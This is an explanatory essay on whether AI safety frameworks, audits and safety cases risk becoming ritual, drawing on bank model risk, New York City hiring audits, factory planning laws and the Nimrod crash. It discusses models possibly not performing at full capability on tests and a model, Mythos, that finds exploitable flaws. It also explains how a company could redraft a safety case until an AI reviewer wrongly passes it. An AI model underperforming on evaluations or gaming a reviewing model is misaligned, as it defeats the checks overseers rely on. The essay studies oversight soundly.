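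Vague promises carry the least legal risk for a company. Imagine two companies with equally dangerous models. The first promises 20 working days of outside testing and gives its testers 18. The second promises "appropriate external input" and gives its testers three. The first has broken its framework and could face a fine. The second can argue that three days were appropriate, and an auditor may have no grounds to disagree. A lawyer advising the first company would suggest deleting the number at the next annual review, even though its model was tested for six times as long.

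The audit of the second company would then be close to a ritual. The company could fail over a missing document or a late report, but the audit would reveal little about the danger. The Illinois auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough authority. This could uncover a real weakness even if the framework is vague, but it doesn't test the model.

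Companies have some reasons to be specific. A business customer may trust a clear promise more than a vague one, and safety staff can cite a written number when they argue with the product team. New York's "in detail" requirement may also give its attorney general a way to challenge an empty framework. But if the worry about vagueness is right, companies will remove numbers and deadlines from their frameworks as lawyers revise them. Anyone can check this by comparing successive versions.

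The EU Code limits the problem by combining company standards with common ones. A company chooses its own risk levels, but they must be measurable, and for each of the four named risks it must define at least one level that its model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin for mistakes such as tests that underestimate the model. Its methods must be at least state of the art, so the standard rises as research improves, without a new law. The company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it must explain that decision to the AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold.

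The Code also has many vague words. One of the most common is "appropriate", which it defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, and that definition leaves a lot open to dispute. But a vague word matters less if an official can reject the company's reading of it. Banks wrote their own model risk policies too, and an examiner could tell a bank that its policy was too weak. The AI Office can ask a company to defend a weak standard, but in California a weak framework can be legal as long as it covers the ten topics and the company does what it promised.

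### What regulators have done so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The maximum fine is in the table above, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026).

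Within weeks, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that this was the regulator's first move under the Act. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests concerning the summer's hacks. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had first looked at the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. This is some evidence that the Commission doesn't consider publishing a document enough. SB 53 doesn't give California's officials a comparable power to demand more documents or test the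 model themselves.

By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of this is a finding that either company broke the rules.

The US state laws have less of a record to judge. New York's act isn't in force yet, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. California's attorney general can already enforce that state's act, but has to go to court to collect a penalty. The California act has no equivalent of the letter in which a bank examiner tells a bank to fix a minor problem by a certain date.

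The European case may depend on whether the AI Act applies. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and at least one of the hacks began in a testing environment. Signatories of the Code have agreed to manage risks during development as well. But the Code is only a way to show compliance with the Act, so it's unclear whether breaking it could justify a fine for something the Act doesn't cover.

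## Are there signs of ritual in AI oversight already?

AI oversight already shows some signs of ritual. Most safety frameworks are too vague for an outsider to tell which test result would stop a release, several companies have weakened their promises to pause, and New York City's audit rule for hiring software has produced few audits and almost no bad results. But at least one AI company has added safeguards and held back a model because of its test results, which couldn't have happened if the tests were only a ritual.

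### What the frameworks promise

Oversight under a safety framework can be substantive only if it can produce a bad result and that result has consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept from each kind of danger, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework that never mentions the subject scores 0% on that criterion, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

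The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. A framework that combined the best passage any company had written on each criterion would have scored 54% (the paper's summary gives 51%), so most companies could score much higher by adopting passages from one another's frameworks.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify. They use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them, so hardly any test result could clearly show that a company had broken its promise. Nine scored zero on looking for dangers that weren't already on their lists. Such a company could test thoroughly whether its models help with biological weapons and still miss a danger that nobody had thought of when it wrote its framework.

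Few frameworks give anyone the power to resist the people who want to release a model. Stelling and colleagues found only one company, Anthropic, with a role close to chief risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. No company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

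The frameworks scored highest on how a company decides whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve getting at least 50%. Many companies have therefore set out who meets, what they read and who signs, but not which findings should stop a release. The checklist report on the invented credit score had the same weakness.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reached a similar view by a different method. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the companies' safety frameworks, system cards, research papers and a company survey. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B-minus, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's failed. The institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It found no procedure at xAI linking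 a crossed threshold to a release decision.

### What the scores can't show

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with careful staff and a thin framework scores lower than one with a detailed framework that everybody ignores. They acknowledge that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. Companies have broken promises in their frameworks. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a system card. Even a company that keeps its promises can get credit for a useless one, such as a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

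The rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that the scorers' organization, SaferAI, helped write. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, but neither is evidence of whether a bad test result would delay a release.

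Scoring frameworks could even encourage ritual. Bank examiners notice a missing document more easily than a shallow analysis, and much the same is true of people who score frameworks. Stelling and colleagues published suggested improvements for each of their 780 scores, and a good lawyer could probably make many of them in a week without anyone running a new test.

Low scores are better evidence than high ones, because outsiders can only hold a company to a promise that is specific. If a company has never published what result would make it hold back a model, outsiders can't tell if it changes its mind after seeing the actual result. It may have written down a limit internally, but outsiders would have to trust that it did.

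### Promises that became vaguer

When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2025, both removed numbers and firm commitments, according to a comparison of successive versions by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
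| DeepMind, updating a safety case | Will update it | May update it if necessary |
| DeepMind, who reviews | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | May show outside testers unredacted publications |
| xAI, telling law enforcement | Will notify immediately | May notify |

xAI also removed its capability thresholds. They had appeared in a draft framework, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests. The final framework came out in August without them. The draft wasn't binding, and nothing published shows that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4. But this is the sequence of events we would expect if a company wanted its reviews to be incapable of coming out badly.

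Some of the changes may have more innocent explanations. There is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research, so DeepMind may have decided that "twice" was more precise than its measurements. Both revisions also came before California's law took effect, although companies could expect it. Neither company explained its changes. California's rule requires companies to justify such changes publicly, which should make the next comparison easier to interpret.

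### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy paired levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each level would need, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer has that commitment.

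The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that one company can't make AI safe by stopping on its own. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, describe a second reason that bears directly on ritual. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause.

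Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says he felt that incentive. The next thresholds implied a need to protect Anthropic's models from theft by governments, and the company's leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or a comparable slowdown. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but he doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

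Karnofsky also thinks the old rules distorted safety work. Staff put a lot of effort into a few measures against model theft, such as limiting how fast data could leave the company's network. He worries that they neglected ordinary security, which protects against many more kinds of attack. Anthropic had already found a similar problem with its testing schedule, which required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. According to the policy's change log, this led teams to prioritize frequency, so Anthropic changed the interval to six months in October 2024.

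In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic has to give the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match.

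Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Some had heard employees say that the policy bound the company in advance, and thought people had chosen jobs because of it. In Anthropic's defense, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But they also think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

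Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a commitment it wouldn't keep. They also value the risk reports, especially for their information about models used only inside the company. Their main worries are that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

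The second worry already looks justified. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. Its reviewers' complaints included a "moving goalpost", although the index doesn't show who was following whom.

The dispute shows that the conditions in the test for ritual can conflict. If a bad finding would halt the company's main business for years, everyone involved has a reason not to make it. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had a similar reason to want a model that produced a lower risk figure. But if nothing has to follow from a bad finding, reviewers can report it freely and managers can ignore it. Anthropic's old policy had the first problem, and its new one may have the second, because the company can now report that the risk is high and release the model anyway, as long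 as it explains why.

Smaller consequences would help with both. In the invented credit-card example, the bank stopped automatic approvals for only one group of applicants, so the risk-control staff could impose the restriction without having to argue over the whole business. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required its board to approve any release above a certain level of capability, or promised minimum staffing for its safety goals. The new policy does require board approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors already pose.

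One part of the policy is close to a ritual by design. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and Anthropic says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without checking whether any of them was right. Anthropic separately aims to have outside experts comment on the risk reports themselves.

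### A second framework for the law

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish details of how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). This document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is in addition to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Where the law's requirements differ from the policy, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents.

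A company has good reasons to keep two separate documents. California's law covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary policy, which covers dangers on the scale of human extinction or the collapse of global systems. The company may also write more candidly in a document that can't easily get it fined.

But the promises that a court can enforce may then differ from the ones that staff use to make decisions. California's attorney general or an Illinois auditor would presumably judge Anthropic's conduct against the framework it wrote for the law, not its voluntary policy. The two documents already cover different risks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers hacking and nuclear and radiological weapons, but version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has no threshold for any of them. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic was able to drop its best-known safety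 commitment by revising only the voluntary policy.

A bank can split its work in the same way, keeping one file for the examiner and the real argument about the model elsewhere. There is no evidence that Anthropic's staff ignore the compliance framework, and the company says much of it developed from practices it had followed for years. Williams and Freund think the risk reports contain broadly the same information that California and the EU require, so one analysis may serve both purposes. Stelling and colleagues, however, chose to score the older voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive than the compliance framework. An auditor could find out which document matters by checking which framework people cited in the records of a few release decisions.

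### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

Illinois has no audits of AI developers to judge yet, but since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

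The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Employers try to stay above 0.8, because under a federal rule of thumb a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

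For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges whether it does, so two could use identical software and only one would need an audit. When no audit can be found, the employer might also not use such software, not know about the law, still be looking for an auditor, have sent its notices by email, have put the report on a page nobody could find, or have decided not to publish a completed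 audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether anyone has broken the law. When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers did publish looked remarkably good, with only nine of their 386 ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

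An employer with a bad audit has a financial reason to hide it. The fine for breaking the city's law is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. So we can't judge from the published audits how biased the tools are, even if every auditor did the work properly.

More audits appeared later. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 that employers and others had made public by early November 2024, still few for a city of that size. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the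 Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when an employer didn't disclose that it used AI. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

These audits improve on the checklist report by measuring something that matters to job applicants. They fall short on the other two conditions, because the law doesn't define a bad result or require employers to change a biased tool. But most employers in the study had no visible audit at all, which fits the view that AI has too little oversight better than the view that it has too much paperwork.

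The law also changed some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. That may have protected some applicants or sent them back to human recruiters, whose bias nobody audits.

Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. It bases coverage on revenue and computing power, so a developer can't easily decide that it's exempt. The state also receives a copy of each audit, so it will notice if one is missing. But a developer that worries about lawsuits will have the same reason employers do to prefer an audit that finds nothing.

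### When a test changed a release

Anthropic provides the best-documented case of a framework changing what a company did. In May 2025 it could no longer show convincingly that its newest model wouldn't help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons. Its framework called for stronger protections in that situation, so Anthropic turned them on. They included filters that screen conversations for help with such weapons, limits on who could get an exemption, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model.

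Karnofsky believes the protections would have been weaker without something like the policy. Many teams had to help build them, each with its own priorities, and customers complained when the filters blocked harmless questions. The policy made it clear that the company's leaders wanted the protections built. Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy, so he has reason to think well of it, but he also says he is unsure that the protections deserved all the effort they got.

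This case clearly meets two conditions of the test, because the review had an unfavorable result and the company did something costly in response. It's less clear how well the finding matched the actual risk. More than nine months later, and after a large randomized trial, Anthropic still didn't have convincing evidence that the risk was high. It had acted because it couldn't show that the risk was low. That is a sensible rule for biological weapons, but it makes it hard to tell afterward how much danger the protections prevented.

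In the first half of 2026, Anthropic went further and restricted access to its model Mythos. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks on them for as little as $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute cites it as a model that a company judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic gave up sales, although news that a model is too dangerous to sell freely is also good advertising.

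The restriction on Mythos is strong evidence that testing can still change a decision, but weaker evidence that frameworks can. None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's new voluntary policy is about hacking. Its compliance framework does cover hacking and may have played a part, but the restriction could equally have come from managers who saw the test results and were alarmed. If so, a company with the same documents but less worried managers might have released the model.

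Few such cases are public, and companies have more reason to announce the restrictions they impose than the ones they consider and reject. Both of these cases come from the company with the highest overall score in each study, so they are weak evidence of what xAI or Mistral would do. In June, Anthropic judged Fable 5, a successor to Mythos, fit to release with added safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

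## Is documentation worth having even when it is partly ritual?

Documentation is usually worth having even when part of it is ritual, but much of its value depends on someone other than the writers checking it against the facts. US factories that had to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals cut their releases by more than comparable factories did. But the British military paid for a long safety case on its Nimrod patrol aircraft that left an obvious fire risk unresolved, and 14 people died when one of the aircraft exploded in 2006.

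### What writing does

Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because its staff couldn't complete the argument that its new model wouldn't help beginners make chemical or biological weapons. People can feel confident about a model for a long time without noticing that they have no good reason to, but they are more likely to notice if they have to write the reason down.

A written claim also gives outsiders something to check. Suppose a safety team tells its managers that the company's filter stops people from getting help with nerve agents. Nobody outside the team can easily check that. If the team has to write down its evidence, the claim becomes "the filter blocked 96 of 100 requests, all in English", and even a reader who knows nothing about filters can ask whether it works in Russian. The record also helps a year later, when the engineer who ran the test has left and a successor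 wants to know what it covered.

Documents also make it harder for a company to deny what it knew or promised. The earlier versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks were public, so researchers could show that the companies had weakened them. Investigators of the London Whale could show that JPMorgan's reviewers had noticed the weak spreadsheet, because the reviewers had written about the problem at the time.

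Some of these benefits remain even if the writers only want to meet a requirement. A bank that lists its models purely to please an examiner still has the list. A company can be sued over a false statement in a system card whether or not anyone thought hard about it. But a careless document can also reassure people who would otherwise have checked for themselves.

### Factories that had to plan

In the early 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law only required managers to study their plant and write a plan. It didn't limit emissions or require any particular equipment. Scholars call this management-based regulation, and the state laws on frontier AI take the same approach.

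Factories in states without planning laws served as a comparison group. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tracked just over 31,000 factories and found that toxic releases fell further at the ones that had to plan. Those factories were also more likely to reduce pollution at the source, for instance by using less of a chemical instead of treating the waste. According to an earlier presentation of the work, cited in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, factories under the planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (27 metric tons) more than comparable factories.

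This is fairly good evidence that a planning requirement can change what companies do. But the factories reported their own releases, and a state that passes such a law may also have stricter inspectors or more worried residents.

The effect may also have been largest at the start. A factory's first plan can turn up savings that nobody had looked for. By the fifth, there may be little left to find, and the manager can copy last year's version. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programs cut a factory's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average. The study covered a broader group of programs, including free advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so it doesn't directly test planning laws. Its result is also an average over many years,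 which could come from a steady effect or from a large one that faded.

Other schemes did less. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary program run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and polluted less than they had in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the program began in 1998. Another study surveyed 3,200 factories, including some that had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer insisted. Managers at those factories reported better results on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at factories without such a system, but no significant difference on anything else. Coglianese and Nash say the overall results range from clearly positive to nonexistent. Research on simply making factories publish their pollution releases is just as mixed. Some studies find a strong effect and others, as Bui and Kapon note, find little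 or none.

Planning probably works best when it uncovers changes that also save the company money. A factory might be able to clean its metal parts with half as much solvent, but a busy manager may never take the time to find that out. Once the law requires the manager to look, the company has its own reasons to act. Coglianese and Nash report that several researchers and officials doubted planning alone could produce the biggest improvements, which need large investments or a different way of doing business. They thought that without better incentives or a real change of attitude, firms might "simply go through the motions".

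The same limit should apply to AI companies. A team preparing a safety case may find that a server is badly protected or that a filter fails in Russian, and the company will probably fix both, because the repairs are easy and the problems embarrassing. If the team finds that the model needs three more months of work when a competitor is about to launch, the safety case doesn't reduce what the company would lose by waiting.

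It also matters whether anyone can check the reports. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and non-reporting penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. The Charles River in Boston became much cleaner after the EPA set a goal of cleaning it up, but the researchers who studied the project gave much of the credit to the accompanying inspections and enforcement. Governments seem to have learned this. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, safety rules that require management systems usually come with other rules aimed at specific dangers. The three state AI laws require management systems but have no rules aimed at specific dangers.

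### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair. Fuel had most likely overflowed, run back along the aircraft and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The crew couldn't get to the fire, and the aircraft exploded. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

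The aircraft had a safety case, which regulations had required for military aircraft since 2002. Work on it ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two stages, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, available online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

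BAE left 40% of the hazards open (unresolved) and about 30% unclassified. Hazard H73, fire from the hot-air pipe, was both open and unclassified. Much of what the safety case said about the pipe and the space around it was wrong, according to the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft.

| What the safety case said | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in that part of the aircraft | That part had no such system |
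| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak every two weeks |

Ground crews could have corrected most of this in an afternoon. But very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed, and the full version could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

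Three organizations had a chance to stop it. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. The Ministry of Defence team had put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and accepted the work. QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 as tolerable.

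Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to read hundreds of pages on the question. The ministry was also going through years of reorganization, with orders to cut the cost of supporting its equipment by 20% in five years.

The Nimrod paperwork contained a plain warning, though the case is often told as an argument against paperwork. Anyone who counted the open hazards in BAE's reports would have known that the work was unfinished. Haddon-Cave did conclude that the military's safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, but he also found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The flaw dated back decades, and nobody had dealt with it in the years when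 the Nimrod had no safety case.

It's harder to say whether this safety case was worse than none. The false claim about a fire-suppression system could easily have discouraged people from asking more about fire, as the military manual points out. Two years before the crash, another pipe in the same hot-air system had burst on a different Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted people to the danger. Without the reassuring document, they might have taken the burst more seriously. But they had ignored fuel leaks for decades before the document existed, so they might just as easily have ignored the burst pipe.

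Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. The review had recommended making them shorter and having the military write them itself, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. It also proposed calling them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

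### Arguing against your own safety case

AI safety cases face a somewhat different danger. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong partly because its writers knew too little about how crews used the aircraft. An AI company's staff know their model better than anyone else does, but their employer wants to release it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the concern that developers will try to show that a system is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. A team that expects its model to be bad at hacking might unintentionally choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal any hacking ability it has.

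The paper's main remedy is to have people argue the opposite case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail even if each piece of evidence looks good. One example is that evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure. The paper also gives estimated probabilities for the defeaters and a measure of how much those estimates vary.

Putting numbers on doubts can change how strong a safety case looks. Suppose a company argues that its model can't help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack. The argument depends on five claims: the test tasks resembled real attacks, the testers gave the model good tools, the model performed as well as it could, nobody can cheaply improve it after release, and the scoring was right. If the company is 95% sure of each, and the five are independent, it should be only 77% sure of the whole argument. If a challenger then persuades the company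 that it should be only 70% sure the model performed as well as it could, its confidence in the whole argument drops to 57%. A reader who saw only the conclusion, "the model does not pose a serious risk", would not know how uncertain it was. The company can also use the numbers to decide which test to run next.

The estimates are still judgments, and a team under pressure can write 99% as easily as 95%. Stating them helps mainly because someone else can then ask where the 99% came from. Questioning a safety case takes different skills from writing one. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, complained in 2008 that safety-case regimes often had people who could build an argument but too few who could find the flaws in one.

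Kelly also described the "apologetic" safety case, which people write after the design is final. By then a redesign costs too much, so they assemble whatever evidence they have and explain why each problem is acceptable. An AI company that starts its safety case the week before launch is likely to do the same. If it starts during training, it can still respond to a weak step in the argument by choosing a different safeguard or testing for another month.

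### Is too much paperwork the wrong worry?

Some people would say that the comparison with banks is misleading. Bankers complained of too many reports, but frontier AI has much less formal oversight. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that regulation was lagging behind the models and that developers were neglecting methods other industries already had. Its examples included internal and external auditors, and a named person responsible for each type of risk.

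Governments have since passed and begun to enforce several laws, but the point still applies. Most of the companies Stelling and colleagues scored got zero on internal audit, and a company with no internal auditors can't have turned internal audit into a ritual.

Fear of bureaucracy is also convenient for anyone who wants no rules. Nobody can prove in advance that a new requirement won't become a ritual, so opponents can raise that objection against every proposal. The objection deserves more attention when it comes from people who say what they would require instead.

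The best reply is that habits formed early in a regime are hard to change later. In 2001, five years before the Nimrod crash, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash reported that railway safety cases tended to be bureaucratic, that companies relied too much on outside experts to write them, and that auditors looked at process. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that audits had "tended to chase paper trails". The military made safety cases compulsory the next year and repeated all of these mistakes despite the public warning. In the United States, SR 11-7 stayed in force for 15 years, and by the end many jobs at banks and consulting firms depended on the existing way of doing things.

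Habits can change. The British military's manual now has a chapter on how safety cases go wrong, with the Nimrod as its main example, but the chapter came after a disaster and a long inquiry. Getting the first AI audits right would be easier than fixing the practice later. An Illinois auditor who only compares documents will be better than none, since someone will at least read them. But once auditors have trained staff, written templates and signed contracts for this work, it will be harder to make them test whether the documents are true.

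The two worries mostly call for different responses. The shortage of oversight is a reason to add auditors and officials, but it also matters what they spend their time on, because their work could become ritual.

### When AI writes the documents

AI can now draft a long safety document in minutes, and another AI can review it just as quickly. That should reduce one of the main burdens of documentation, which is the time it takes. Coglianese and Nash summarize discussions in which one participant guessed that a single US rule on chemical accidents took up close to 100,000 hours of management time a year. If AI did most of that work, companies would have less reason to complain, and regulators would probably ask for more documents.

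Documents with little thought behind them predate AI. Haddon-Cave found that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of the military's safety cases, and that authors padded them to justify the bill and give them a "thud factor". Length was already a poor guide to effort. With AI, a careless company can produce a document that is also well organized, clearly written and free of the small errors that used to reveal carelessness.

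When AI writes the documentation, the biggest loss is the thinking that writing forces people to do. A manager who asks a model for a persuasive safety case will get one, and may never discover which step is a guess. Having the same model argue the other side would recover some of that thinking, provided the manager reads the objections and has to answer them. Other benefits of documentation don't depend on who writes it. A company is still responsible for a statement it publishes, and a successor can still look up what a test covered. AI may also improve the records, because it can log every test as it happens, including those a tired engineer would leave out.

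AI could help even more with reading. The Nimrod reports failed partly because the people who signed them off hadn't read them, and an AI reviewer would have listed every open hazard within minutes. It could also compare a new safety framework with the old one line by line, or check each number in a system card against the test logs. An official with a small staff could then examine far more documentation.

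But a company can test its safety case on an AI reviewer before submitting it. Suppose a regulator's reviewing model wrongly approves 10% of flawed safety cases, and the company has access to a similar model. It can keep redrafting and submit only a version that passes. If each flawed draft has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65% with 10 drafts and 88% with 20. The drafts cost almost nothing, and nobody at the company has to intend to deceive the regulator. Staff would just be fixing whatever the reviewer flagged, much as bank developers adjusted their models until they passed the tests in the validators' handbook. The two models may also miss the same flaws, particularly if the same company trained both.

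Regulators can make rehearsal less useful by asking for things that are harder to prepare in advance. The EU Code already requires randomly chosen examples from each test. An official could also ask the manager who signed the safety case to explain its weakest step in person, without the document. QinetiQ's representatives asked no intelligent questions at the key Nimrod meetings, and a few such questions would probably have revealed that nobody there knew what was in the reports.

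A perfect reader can check a claim only against the records it receives. If BAE's drawings had contained the same error as its safety case, an AI reviewer would have approved both because they agreed. Someone would have had to open the panel to discover that there was no fire-suppression system inside.

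## Can AI safety be tested against outcomes, as bank models are?

Companies can test AI safety against outcomes when a harm happens often enough to count, but not when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened. Even for countable harms, AI companies seldom publish predictions that the counts could prove wrong. Banks found ways to weaken their tests even though trading models are easier to test. A trading model makes a prediction every day, and the bank knows by the evening whether its losses were bigger than predicted.

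### How supervisors back-test a trading model

The strongest outcome test in banking checks value-at-risk (VaR), the measure that JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office got wrong in 2012. The test comes from *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors who agree on common standards.

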